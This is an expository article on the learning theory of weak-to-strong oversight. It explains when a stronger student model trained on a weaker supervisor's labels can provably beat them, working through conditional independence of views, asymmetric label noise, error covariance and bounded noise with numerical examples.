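# View-Independence Assumptions Under Which Weak-to-Strong Oversight Provably Works

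## Weak-to-strong oversight and why it needs an assumption

Weak-to-strong oversight means training a capable AI model on labels from a less capable supervisor, in the hope that the model ends up more accurate than those labels. The supervisor can be a person, a smaller model or a crude rule. A label can be any judgment about an example, such as whether a film review is positive, which of two answers is better, or whether a program is safe to run. The topic is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the mathematics goes back to research in the 1990s on learning from unlabelled examples.

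The usual ways of steering language models rely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether such code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so some of their labels would be wrong.

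One response is to improve the labels. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who may then decide better than an unaided judge would. Task decomposition breaks a question into pieces small enough for a person to check. These methods are usually called scalable oversight. Weak-to-strong training leaves the labels as they are and relies on how the model generalises from them. Burns and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, and a developer can use both, since even a good debate will leave some labels wrong. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists both approaches and asks for experimental and theoretical evidence on when either works and how large the remaining errors are.

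### The setup and its measure

Nobody can yet run the experiment with people supervising superhuman models, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran an analogy in which a small language model stood in for the human. Both this model and a much larger one had been pretrained, meaning they had already learned from a large body of text. The researchers fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, by training it further on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and the large model, the student, was fine-tuned on these weak labels. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and took its performance as the ceiling.

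Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is that model's accuracy on test examples with correct labels. Say the supervisor gets 70% right, the ceiling model 90%, and the student 82%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A student at 70% scores 0 and a student at 66% scores −0.2. Since PGR is a ratio, it hides the size of the gain: with a supervisor at 88% and the same ceiling, a student at 89.2% also scores 0.6.

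Both the ceiling and the score require correct answers, which the experimenters have but a real overseer of a superhuman model would not. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with smaller open models, concluded that even a student that happens to generalise well needs checking against something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. The experimental setup is also easier than the real problem in two ways that Burns and colleagues point out. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, but these students were not pretrained to predict the mistakes of small models. The pretraining text also already contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks.

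The students usually beat their supervisors, though by much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) uses the same setup. It reports that two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23, while a team of AI agents looking for better methods reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding. A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave no statistically significant gain. So a method can close nearly the whole gap on one dataset and do little elsewhere, and the score alone doesn't explain why. To explain the difference, we would have to identify some property of the data, the labels and the student that was present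 in one case and missing in the other.

### Why a student might simply copy

It is surprising that the student can do better than its labels. OpenAI concedes in its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the student "may simply learn to imitate all the errors the weak supervisor makes". Some notation lets us state this worry precisely.

Each example x has a true label y and a weak label ỹ, and f is the function that the student computes after training. The student's *true error*, err(f, y), is the probability that f disagrees with the true label on a random example. Its *weak error*, err(f, ỹ), is the probability that f disagrees with the weak label. The supervisor's error rate is α. Most theorems use a separate α for each true class, because a supervisor may be much worse on one class than on another. Training reduces weak error, but the developer cares about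 true error.

If weak error reaches zero, f and ỹ are the same function, true error is α, and PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues expect plain fitting with unlimited data to produce this outcome. EleutherAI likewise observes that weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the student not being too good at the objective it trains on.

A low but nonzero weak error doesn't establish that the student beats the supervisor either. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 film reviews, each positive or negative, and the trained student disagrees with the weak label on 150. Because there are only two labels, each disagreement either corrects a supervisor mistake or introduces a new error. If 120 are corrections and 30 are new errors, the student is wrong on 200 − 120 + 30 = 110 reviews, or 11%. If 60 are corrections and 90 are new errors, it is wrong on 230, or 23%. The weak error, which is the rate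 of disagreement with the weak labels, is 15% in both cases. In this two-label setting, the student beats the supervisor exactly when more than half of its disagreements fall on the supervisor's mistakes, but the training objective penalises all disagreements equally.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example in which a student can easily copy its supervisor. The supervisor is a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. Suppose the student is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. It can reach zero weak error by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible", and zero on every other word. It then repeats every mistake the rule makes and has no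 basis for classifying reviews with neither word. It therefore shows neither of the two gains that Lang and colleagues want to explain: *pseudolabel correction*, where the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the examples that carry them, and *coverage expansion*, where it is accurate on examples that the supervisor left unlabelled.

They also trained a student that could not copy the rule so easily, a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. Here the rule labeled each review by whichever of the two words occurred more often. On negative reviews the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive reviews the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The student disagreed with the rule on 12% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones. By the count above, the student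 was right in about four in five of these disagreements on negative reviews, but in a little under half on positive ones. These fractions are rough because each figure is the worst of five training runs, and the figures need not come from the same run.

The bag-of-words and SentenceBERT students differ in their *hypothesis class*, written F, which is the set of functions a student can compute after training. The bag-of-words student's class contains the supervisor's rule, but the SentenceBERT student's class apparently contains nothing that matches it exactly.

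A student can fail to copy its supervisor even without a restricted hypothesis class. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which supervisor and student share the same hypothesis class and training rule, with no early stopping. The student can still outperform the supervisor because a limited number of weak labels doesn't fully determine the supervisor's function. It needs enough labels to learn from, but not so many that it also learns the supervisor's errors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining is decisive for language models because it starts the student close enough to the right answer for flawed labels to move it closer. These results partly resolve the copying puzzle, but in both, a student that fails to copy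 improves only under further conditions, since it must fail to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes more than its correct labels.

### Two views of one example

The oldest condition that guarantees this concerns what the supervisor and student see. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to find the home pages of university courses. They had two kinds of evidence about each web page, the words on the page and the words in links to it. Each is a *view* of the same example. A view is *sufficient* if it is enough, in principle, to determine the true label, and they assumed that both views were sufficient.

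Let the supervisor use the first view, x1, and the student the second, x2. The supervisor might be a rule that calls a page a course home page whenever the word "handouts" appears on it. The student reads only link text. The two views are *conditionally independent given the label* if, once the true label is known, one of them carries no further information about the other:

P(x2 | x1, y) = P(x2 | y)

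Suppose 70% of course home pages contain "handouts". Under the condition, that figure is the same among course pages whose links read "CS 101 homework" and those whose links read "my Tuesday class". A rule that identifies course pages by the word "handouts" misses the other 30%, and link text doesn't help predict which ones it misses. The two views are still strongly correlated across all pages, because both are evidence about the same label. The condition only rules out any connection beyond that. It would fail if people who link to a page with handouts tended to write "handouts here".

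The weak label depends only on x1, so it too is independent of x2 once y is fixed. The supervisor is normally a fixed function of its input. The "handouts" rule, for example, mislabels the same pages every time. But a student that is given only the links cannot learn to reproduce these mistakes, because among pages with the same y, the links carry no information about which ones are mislabeled. For that student, the mistakes are effectively random.

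In most weak-to-strong experiments both models receive the same text, so a view has to mean the part or representation of an example that a predictor relies on. The bag-of-words student fails the condition about as badly as possible, because its view includes the two words that the rule uses and so completely determines the weak label.

Blum and Mitchell thought the independence condition somewhat plausible for web pages as a starting point, since one person writes the page and another writes the link, but they then took much of that back. Independence requires that every combination of views allowed by the true labels can occur. If so, only four ways of classifying pages make the two views always agree: the correct one, its exact reverse, and the two that give every page the same label. Unlabelled pages would then nearly determine the correct classification, which is a lot to expect of real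 data.

### How the proofs work

Guarantees of this kind have two steps. The first relates true error to weak error, over all possible examples, for every function in F. A crude relation holds with no assumption at all. If f is wrong, then either f disagrees with the weak label or the weak label is itself wrong, so

err(f, y) ≤ err(f, ỹ) + α

This inequality is of little use because its right-hand side is never below α. If F contains the true labelling, which has weak error α, then a student that minimises weak error has weak error of at most α, and the inequality caps its true error at 2α. In the example of 1,000 reviews the cap is 40%, and nothing assumed so far rules out an error that high. A student that repeats all 200 of the supervisor's mistakes and gets 200 correctly labelled reviews wrong fits the weak labels exactly as well as a perfect student does. More elaborate bounds can have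 the same defect. Lang and colleagues show that an earlier result for labelling rules, applied to their film-review example, bounds the student's error on the labelled reviews only by 4α(1 − α). That is 64% when α is 20%, and it exceeds α whenever α is below three quarters.

An assumption about the data must replace the crude relation with an error bound that can fall below α. In effect, it says that any function in F that fits the supervisor's mistakes must disagree with the supervisor elsewhere. Conditional independence achieves this most simply, because weak error then increases linearly with true error within each true class (provided α is below one half), so reducing weak error also reduces true error.

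The second step is a sampling argument. The student sees a finite number of weak labels, so its disagreement rate on the training set is only an estimate of its weak error. Suppose F holds a million functions and the student trains on 10,000 independently drawn examples. By a standard bound, with 95% probability, the measured disagreement rate of every function in F lies within about 3 percentage points of its weak error. The weak error of the function that fits the sample best is then at most about 6 points higher than the lowest in the class. For infinite classes, a measure of complexity replaces the count of functions, but the reasoning is the same. Blum and Mitchell's proof follows a similar pattern. It uses independence to treat the supervisor's mistakes as random noise, then applies a known result about learners that tolerate such noise.

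The second step doesn't use true labels. Collecting more weak labels shrinks the 3 points but doesn't change the first step, so if the assumption is false, extra labels only bring the student closer to the function in F that best imitates the supervisor.

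## The guarantee when the supervisor's errors are independent of the student's view

Blum and Mitchell's theorem allows the supervisor to be only slightly better than chance. They define a *weakly useful predictor* as a rule that gives the positive label to a non-negligible share of examples and is right about those examples noticeably more often than a random pick would be. Suppose 220 of 1,000 web pages are course home pages, about the proportion in their data, and a rule picks out 100 pages, of which 40 are course home pages. The rule is weakly useful because 40% of its picks are course home pages, compared with 22% of all pages. It makes 240 mistakes (60 wrong picks and 180 missed course home pages), while always answering "not a course page" would produce only 220 but give no information about any particular page.

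The theorem requires two sufficient and conditionally independent views, and an algorithm that can learn the student's hypothesis class from randomly mislabelled examples. A weakly useful predictor on x1 then labels a large supply of unlabelled examples, and a student that sees only x2 can reach any desired accuracy by training on those labels, without anyone supplying correct ones.

### From weak error to true error

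A short calculation shows why this works. Take only the examples of one true class. The supervisor mislabels a fraction α of them, and the student is wrong on a fraction e. With two possible labels, student and supervisor disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If their errors are independent within the class, then

P(student wrong, supervisor right) = e(1 − α)

P(student right, supervisor wrong) = (1 − e)α

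The weak error is the sum of the two:

weak error = α + (1 − 2α) × true error

and so

true error = (weak error − α) / (1 − 2α)

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of positive examples and the student disagrees with it on 32%. The student's true error is (0.32 − 0.30)/0.40, or 5%. Out of 1,000 positives, the supervisor mislabels 300 and the student 50. Independence means 30% of the student's errors, or 15, fall on examples the supervisor also got wrong. The student therefore corrects 285 of the supervisor's errors and mislabels 35 examples that the supervisor got right, which gives the 320 disagreements.

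Lang and colleagues state the formula for true error as an upper bound because they allow more than two labels. The student and supervisor can then both be wrong and still disagree, which raises the weak error without changing the true error.

As long as α is below one half, the factor 1 − 2α is positive, so a function in the class with lower weak error also has lower true error. The weak error is always at least α, and it equals α only if the student makes no mistakes. Anyone who knew α and trusted the independence assumption could calculate the student's accuracy from how often it agrees with the supervisor.

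If a student disagrees with its supervisor less often than the supervisor is wrong, the two must share more mistakes than independence allows. This apparently happened on the positive film reviews in Lang and colleagues' experiment, where the keyword rule was wrong 33% of the time but the student disagreed with it at most 29% of the time. *Trust Functions* (2026) lists inherited systematic mistakes among the reasons students still fall short of models trained on correct labels.

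Under the full assumption, the guarantee also covers examples that the supervisor left unlabelled (coverage expansion), with no further assumption needed. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022) describes a medical case in which the two views come from different sources. Labelling rules read a radiologist's note, and the student sees only the X-ray. Some notes trigger no rule, so some X-rays get no label. If note and image are independent given the diagnosis, then within each class, whether a rule applies is unrelated to what the image looks like, so the student makes mistakes equally often on labelled and unlabelled X-rays. The paper calls the independence assumption strong, and it could plausibly fail here. A radiologist may write vaguer notes about blurred images, and the rules would then make most of their mistakes on the images that are also hardest for the student.

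### What the proof needs from each view

The calculation requires only that the two sets of errors be independent. They are independent for every function the student might learn if the weak label is independent of x2 given y. The rest of x1 can depend on x2 in any way. Blum and Mitchell's pages came from four universities, and links to a page that mentions Cornell will often mention Cornell too, so page text and link text are dependent even among course home pages. This dependence does not harm the "handouts" rule if the word is as common on Cornell's course pages as on course pages elsewhere, and the same is true of non-course pages.

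A slightly weaker assumption is enough if the supervisor gives a score instead of a yes or no. A 2009 blog post, *The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training*, argues that only the average score within each class has to be the same across all values of x2. The scores could then vary more for some kinds of link than for others, as long as they were not systematically higher or lower.

The student can become perfect only if its view, x2, is sufficient, since training can't extract information that x2 doesn't contain. The supervisor's view, x1, doesn't need to be sufficient, because the goal doesn't require a perfect function of x1. Sufficiency can't replace independence, as the blog post shows by copying every feature of an example and treating the original and the copy as the two views. If the original is sufficient, both views are, but the student then learns from predictions based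 on exactly the information in its own view, so there is no reason to expect it to improve on them.

Full independence of x1 and x2 matters in co-training, where two predictors take turns labelling examples for each other. Each round produces a new supervisor, and we don't know in advance which function of its view it will compute. To apply the same argument in every round, we need independence for any function it might compute, which in effect means independence of the complete views. Ordinary weak-to-strong training has one fixed supervisor and one round, so it needs a considerably weaker assumption than Blum and Mitchell's.

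Blum and Mitchell trained one classifier on page text and another on link text, using only 12 correctly labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added to the training data the one page it most confidently called a course page and the three it most confidently called something else, and then both retrained. Averaged over five random splits of the data, the page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. This shows that the method can help, but it is weak evidence about independence, which they didn't measure. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that models often beat the labels they learned from even when the two views were highly dependent. Independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for improvement, and weaker conditions on the views can also support a guarantee.

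### The supervisor's mistakes as random noise

Blum and Mitchell's proof treats the supervisor's errors as random noise instead of using the calculation above. Under independence, the weak labels that the student sees have the same distribution as correct labels flipped at random, with one flipping probability for positives and another for negatives.

Some learning algorithms fail under such noise. For example, an algorithm that discards a candidate function at its first disagreement with a label would, at α = 0.30, discard the correct function after about three examples on average. Algorithms that rely on averages over many examples do much better. The theorem covers every hypothesis class that is learnable from *statistical queries*, meaning by an algorithm that uses only estimated averages over the data and never individual labels.

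Lang and colleagues object to treating weak supervision as noise, because the supervisor's labels come from a fixed function rather than a random process. The objection seems right for most weak-to-strong experiments, where the student reads the same text as the supervisor and that text determines the weak label. It doesn't undermine Blum and Mitchell's proof, because their student can't see what the supervisor's mistakes depend on.

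Which label we hold fixed also matters. Lang and colleagues point out that some earlier work on labelling rules assumed that the input and the *true* label are independent given the *weak* label. The weak label would then already contain everything the input reveals about the truth, and training a student on it would gain nothing.

### Unequal error rates

Suppose a human reviewer checks 1,000 unsafe programs and 1,000 safe ones. The reviewer fails to flag 60% of the unsafe programs and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. For the unsafe programs, the formula becomes

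weak error = 0.60 − 0.20 × true error

and the student can now lower its weak error by being wrong more often. For the safe programs, weak error still rises with true error. A student that simply fits the labels will therefore never flag anything. It is wrong on all 1,000 unsafe programs, or 50% overall, while the reviewer made 700 mistakes, or 35%.

The labels still contain the information the student needs. An unsafe program has a 40% chance of being flagged and a safe one has a 10% chance. If the student's view is sufficient and the student learns to predict the probability of a flag, it will predict 40% for every unsafe program and 10% for every safe one. The usual threshold of 50% misses all the unsafe programs, but any threshold between 10% and 40% separates the two groups perfectly.

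This works whenever the error rates on positives and negatives, α₊ and α₋, add up to less than 1, which means that positives get the positive label more often than negatives do. If the rates add up to exactly 1, both groups get the positive label equally often, so the label carries no information about the true class. Blum and Mitchell prove that every weakly useful predictor satisfies the condition. The rule that picked out 100 web pages satisfies it with a total of 90%, since it misses 82% of course pages and wrongly picks 8% of the others.

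Blum and Mitchell's own remedy is to add more noise. If the student's trainer changes a randomly chosen third of the reviewer's "safe" labels to flags, the reviewer's error rate falls from 60% to 40% on unsafe programs and rises from 10% to 40% on safe ones. The rates are now equal and below one half, so plain fitting works. If the rates are unknown, Blum and Mitchell try every possible number of flips and compare the resulting functions on a separate test set.

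A simpler option is to minimize *balanced error*, the average of a function's error rates on the two classes. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska et al., 2016) cites a result that the function with the lowest balanced error on the weak labels also has the lowest balanced error on the true labels, whatever the noise rates, provided the labels are informative in the right direction. Minimizing balanced error in practice means giving the flagged and unflagged programs equal total weight in training. For the reviewer's labels, this is equivalent to a threshold of 25%, the overall share of flagged programs.

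### When the student's view does not settle the label

So far x2 has determined the true label. Often it will only make one label more likely than the other, and then the choice of threshold affects which examples the student gets right. With the reviewer's error rates,

P(flag | x2) = 0.10 + 0.30 × P(unsafe | x2)

so a program is more likely unsafe than safe exactly when its chance of a flag is above 25%. But this threshold depends on the reviewer's error rates, and the weak labels may not reveal them. Suppose the student's view distinguishes only three kinds of program. The table shows how often the reviewer flags each kind, and two explanations that fit those figures equally well. In both, the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of safe programs.

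| Kind of program | Flagged | Actually unsafe, if the reviewer catches 40% of unsafe programs | Actually unsafe, if the reviewer catches 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 22% | 40% | 67% |
| C | 28% | 60% | 100% |

The most accurate student flags only kind C if the reviewer catches 40%, but flags both B and C if the reviewer catches 28%. More weak labels would only make the "flagged" column more precise.

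Blanchard and colleagues, extending a 2013 paper by Clayton Scott, Blanchard and others, remove this ambiguity with a condition they call *mutual irreducibility*. It requires that neither the distribution of x2 among positives nor its distribution among negatives be a mixture that contains some share of the other. Equivalently, some values of x2 must make the positive label as close to certain as we like, and others must do the same for the negative label. The 28% explanation meets the condition because kind A is always safe and kind C is always unsafe. The 40% explanation fails it because no kind of program is unsafe more than 60% of the time. Two bell curves with different centres satisfy the condition if they have equal widths. If their widths differ, they don't satisfy it, but they come close when their centres are far apart.

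They prove that, given this condition as well as conditional independence and a weakly useful predictor, an algorithm exists whose error approaches the lowest that the student's view allows. The views no longer have to be sufficient. But the guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit, because the method has to estimate how much of one distribution is present in another, and Blanchard and others had shown that no estimator converges at a fixed rate for all distributions. So there is no general answer to how many weak labels are enough.

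I think the more serious difficulty for oversight is that weak labels can never show the condition to be false. Blanchard and colleagues show that as long as flagged and unflagged examples differ at all, exactly one explanation satisfies the condition, and it attributes as much as possible to labelling mistakes. In the table, their method would estimate that the reviewer catches 28% even if the reviewer really catches 40%, because it would attribute ambiguity in the student's view to reviewer error. A set of correct labels large enough to measure the reviewer's error rates would fix this, but it would also make the condition unnecessary.

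Their experiments give some idea of how well the estimates work when the assumptions hold. In two datasets, artificial waveforms and handwritten digits, they made 25% of the labels wrong in one group and 10% in the other. Their preferred estimator gave 28% and 10% for the waveforms, and 26% and 13% for the digits. A simpler estimator, based on the highest and lowest probabilities that a trained model predicts, gave 14% and 19% for the waveforms, wrongly putting the second group's error rate above the first's. The experiments used randomly chosen errors, so real supervisors may well be harder to assess.

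### What the guarantee costs in data

Noisy labels carry less information than correct ones, so the student needs more of them. Suppose it has to choose between the correct function and one that is wrong on 5% of examples. The two differ only on that 5%, so only the weak labels there can help. Let α be the same in both classes. Each of these labels is a vote, and it favours the correct function with probability 1 − α. Among m votes, the correct function leads by (1 − 2α)m on average, while chance shifts the lead by up to about √m. For the lead to stand out from chance, m has to grow in proportion to

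1 / (1 − 2α)²

This factor is about 6 at α = 0.30, 25 at α = 0.40 and 100 at α = 0.45.

The earlier student, with a million possible functions and 10,000 weak labels, had a weak error at most about 6 percentage points above the lowest possible. If the class contains the correct function, dividing this gap by 1 − 2α gives a bound on the true error. At α = 0.30 the bound is 15%, half the supervisor's error rate. At α = 0.45 it is 60%, which is useless. Bringing it back to 15% would take about 160,000 labels, which may be practical if the supervisor is a small model or a keyword rule, but probably not if it is a person.

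Discarding labels can therefore improve the student's accuracy. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* derives the trade-off between the number of labels and their accuracy under conditional independence. For a rough version, we can use the factor above and count each label as (1 − 2α)² of a correct one. Then 10,000 labels at α = 0.30 are worth 1,600 correct labels, and if the more reliable half has α = 0.20, those 5,000 are worth 1,800. In the paper's experiments, the researchers kept the labels that agreed best with the labels of similar examples. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.65 points over 70 combinations of dataset, model and labelling method, though they used correct labels to decide how many to keep. Always keeping 60% gave a median gain of 1.7 points. The student in these text tasks could read whatever the labelling rules had read, so the gains support discarding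 doubtful labels but are not evidence that the errors were independent of the student's view.

Independence also reduces the number of *correct* labels a learner needs. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2011), in *Supervised Learning and Co-training*, asked how much of this saving comes from the assumption alone and how much from unlabelled data. Let ε be the error we are willing to accept, and let d measure the complexity of the hypothesis class, with d₁ and d₂ for the two views. If we leave out constants, logarithmic factors and some further properties of the classes, the learner needs the following numbers of correct labels.

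| Setting | Correct labels needed | With d = 100 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | d/ε | 10,000 |
| Independent views, no unlabelled data | √(d₁d₂/ε) | 1,000 |
| Independent views, plentiful unlabelled data | 1 | 1 |

The square root appears because the learner can be unsure about one view as long as the other determines the label. It errs only when both views leave it unsure. If each view does so on 10% of examples, independently, both do so on only 1%. The learner therefore needs only enough labels to be unsure on 10% of examples in each view, which is far fewer than it would need to reach 1%.

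The assumption alone does reduce the number of labels needed, but going from 1,000 labels to one also requires unlabelled data. The learner uses the one remaining label to determine which of two opposite classifications is correct. In weak-to-strong training the supervisor provides this information, which is why such a poor supervisor can be enough when the views are truly independent.

Darnstädt and colleagues also found that without unlabelled data the saving shrinks when one class is rare. Ordinary learning doesn't become much harder, but the views are independent only within each class, and doubts about a rare class tend to coincide. Suppose 1% of programs are unsafe and each view leaves the learner in doubt only about half of these. The learner is then in doubt about 0.5% of all programs on each view, and about a quarter of the unsafe ones, or 0.25% of all programs, on both. That is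 a hundred times more than if the doubts were independent across the whole population. In their bounds, the number of labels can grow by a factor of about seven when the rarer class shrinks from half of all examples to 1%. They add that a weaker condition than independence may give no saving without unlabelled data.

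## What happens when the errors are not independent

The formula that turned a weak error of 32% into a true error of 5% assumed that the student and the supervisor are wrong together only as often as chance would produce. If they share more mistakes than that, we need one more quantity, the *error covariance* κ:

κ = P(both wrong) − α × true error

Suppose there are two labels and the supervisor has the same error rate α on both classes. The weak error is then the sum of the two error rates minus twice the shared mistakes, because a shared mistake counts in both rates but is not a disagreement:

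weak error = α + true error − 2 × P(both wrong)

Writing P(both wrong) as α × true error + κ gives

weak error = α + (1 − 2α) × true error − 2κ

When κ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. If α differed between the classes, we would have to calculate κ within each class, because a student and a supervisor that both do worse on the same class share extra mistakes even when their errors are independent within each class.

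The table applies the identity to 1,000 examples with α = 0.30 and a weak error of 0.32.

| κ | Student's true error | Shared mistakes | Supervisor's mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15 | 285 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 40 | 260 | 60 |
| 0.03 | 20% | 90 | 210 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.07 | 40% | 190 | 110 | 210 |

Each extra 0.01 of κ adds 5 points to the true error. At κ = 0.05 the student is wrong as often as its supervisor, so the gain disappears. This takes only modest dependence, with a correlation of about 0.24 between their errors, where 1 would mean they are always wrong together. Whether real pairs of models stay below this level is an empirical question. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) approaches it by measuring how similar the supervisor and student are before weak-to-strong training.

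The last term of the identity also affects what the student learns. Training minimises weak error, and a function can lower its weak error by sharing the supervisor's mistakes. The correct function shares none, so its weak error is α. It has the lowest weak error in the hypothesis class only if every alternative f satisfies

2κ(f) < (1 − 2α) × true error(f)

There is a simpler way to read this condition. An alternative f differs from the correct function only on the examples that f gets wrong. On each of those, the weak label agrees with one of the two. So f fits the weak labels better than the truth does exactly when the supervisor is wrong on more than half of the examples that f gets wrong. If s is the supervisor's error rate on those examples, the identity becomes

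weak error = α + (1 − 2s) × true error

Independence means that s equals α for every f. A guarantee only requires s to stay below one half by a known margin. If s is at most 0.40 for every function in the class, and the weak error is 0.32 with α = 0.30, then the true error is at most 0.02/0.20, or 10%. In the row of the table where the gain disappears, s is 140/300, or 47%.

A supervisor can also miss part of the task so completely that its labels contain no trace of it. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study this with three small neural networks that output numbers instead of classes. One network generates the true answers, the second is the teacher, and the third, the student, learns to imitate the teacher. The true answers depend on a factor that the teacher lacks, and Hara and Hino vary that factor's strength. They prove that increasing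 it does not affect the student's training or its imitation error but raises the student's true error, which rises faster when the network that generates the true answers has more units.

They distinguish this failure from one in which the student is too small to imitate the teacher well. A developer may not be able to tell the two apart from the training loss alone, although the first calls for a better teacher and the second for a larger student. In their model, the student learns about the task only from the teacher's outputs. A pretrained student might already represent the missing factor, but the weak labels would not train it to use that factor.

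### When the student sees everything the supervisor sees

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the student receives the same text as its supervisor, unlike the student in Blum and Mitchell's setup. This makes exact independence impossible for any supervisor of practical interest.

To prove this, take the examples of one true class and let W be the event that the supervisor is wrong. The supervisor is a fixed function of its input. If the student receives that whole input, the student's view determines whether W occurs. Conditional independence requires W to be independent of everything in the student's view, so W has to be independent of itself:

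P(W and W) = P(W) × P(W)

The left side is α and the right side is α². They are equal only if α is 0 or 1, meaning the supervisor is always right or always wrong within the class. At α = 0.30 the two sides are 0.30 and 0.09. The difference, 0.21, is κ for a student that copies its supervisor. The identity then gives a weak error of 0.30 + 0.12 − 0.42 = 0, as expected for a student that never disagrees with its supervisor.

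Some supervisors are partly random. A human reviewer gets tired, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. The student can't see this randomness, so independence is possible again, but only if the chance of a mistake is the same for every example in the class. For example, a code reviewer would have to be as likely to miss an obvious bug as a subtle one.

The assumption therefore has to concern what the student can *learn*, since restricting what it receives is rarely an option. The identity allows this because it involves κ only for functions in the student's hypothesis class. A student may receive every word of a film review and still be unable to compute a rule that counts two of them. Zeinalpour and Najafi sort earlier theories by the advantage they give the student. In some, the student can represent more than its supervisor. In others, the student's training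 penalises complex functions more heavily or differently, or stops before the student has absorbed all the errors.

We can't tell from the supervisor's accuracy alone whether such an advantage is enough. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) compares two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The cases differ only in whether the largest component of that error lies outside the set of functions that a linear student can represent. The student's error is 3 when it does and 6 when it doesn't, because the student filters out errors that it can't represent and inherits the rest in full. In the regression analysis of *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), part of the teacher's error also reaches the student, through the overlap between their features, and remains however many examples the teacher labels.

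### The supervisor's majority answer

For a flexible student we can say exactly which mistakes survive. Suppose its view is sufficient, it can learn any function of that view, and it has unlimited weak labels. Let v be one value of the view, and let α(v) be the supervisor's error rate among examples with that value. The student can't tell these examples apart, so it has to give them all the same answer. The answer with the lowest weak error is the one the supervisor gives most often. Because the view is sufficient, all these examples have the same true label, and the student is right about all of them if α(v) is below one half and wrong about all of them if it is above. Averaged over all examples,

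supervisor's error = average of α(v)

student's error = share of examples with α(v) above ½

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) defines the *corrupted Bayes classifier* as the function that picks the more probable noisy label at each point. This classifier equals the correct function if the supervisor is right more often than wrong at every point the student can distinguish.

So the student removes mistakes that are spread thinly and amplifies mistakes that are concentrated. The table shows four supervisors. In the last three rows, all the mistakes fall in one region that holds 36% of the data and that the student can't subdivide.

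| Where the supervisor is wrong | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's weak error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8% of examples of every kind | 19.8% | 0% | 19.8% |
| 45% of examples in the region | 16.2% | 0% | 16.2% |
| 55% of examples in the region | 19.8% | 36% | 16.2% |
| All examples in the region | 36% | 36% | 0% |

In the third row the student is much worse than its supervisor. Out of 1,000 examples, 360 lie in the region, and the supervisor mislabels 198 of them. The student adopts the majority answer, so it is wrong on all 360. If a model trained on correct labels would make no mistakes, the performance gap recovered is −0.82. The supervisor in the first row has the same overall accuracy, but its student makes no mistakes.

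The second and third rows also have the same weak error. In one, the student disagrees with the supervisor on the 45% of the region that the supervisor gets wrong, and in the other, it disagrees on the 45% that the supervisor gets right.

A flexible student with a sufficient view and unlimited data still makes at most twice as many mistakes as its supervisor, because wherever the student is wrong, the supervisor is wrong at least half the time. In the third row, this limit is an error rate of 39.6%.

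Extra labels make the student more likely to be wrong in such a region. If it follows the majority of the labels it has seen there, it is wrong with probability 55% after one label, about 84% after 101 labels, and almost certainly wrong after 1,001. Its expected error over all the data rises from 19.8% to about 30% and then to 36%.

The result also explains when a student copies a supervisor that is a fixed function of its input. If the student can distinguish every input, α(v) is always 0 or 1, and the majority answer is the supervisor's answer. A coarser view pools mislabelled examples with correctly labelled ones, which may then outnumber them. The view must be coarse enough for this to happen everywhere but fine enough to determine the true label. Bounds based on expansion, which require links between mislabelled and correctly labelled examples, make a similar idea precise.

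### Bounded noise

Statisticians know a slightly stronger version of the pointwise condition as *bounded noise*, or Massart noise, after the mathematician Pascal Massart. It requires a constant β below one half such that α(v) is at most β at every point. Wherever a function f is wrong, its weak error exceeds that of the correct function by 1 − 2α(v), which is at least 1 − 2β. Adding this up over all the examples that f gets wrong gives

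true error ≤ (weak error − α) / (1 − 2β)

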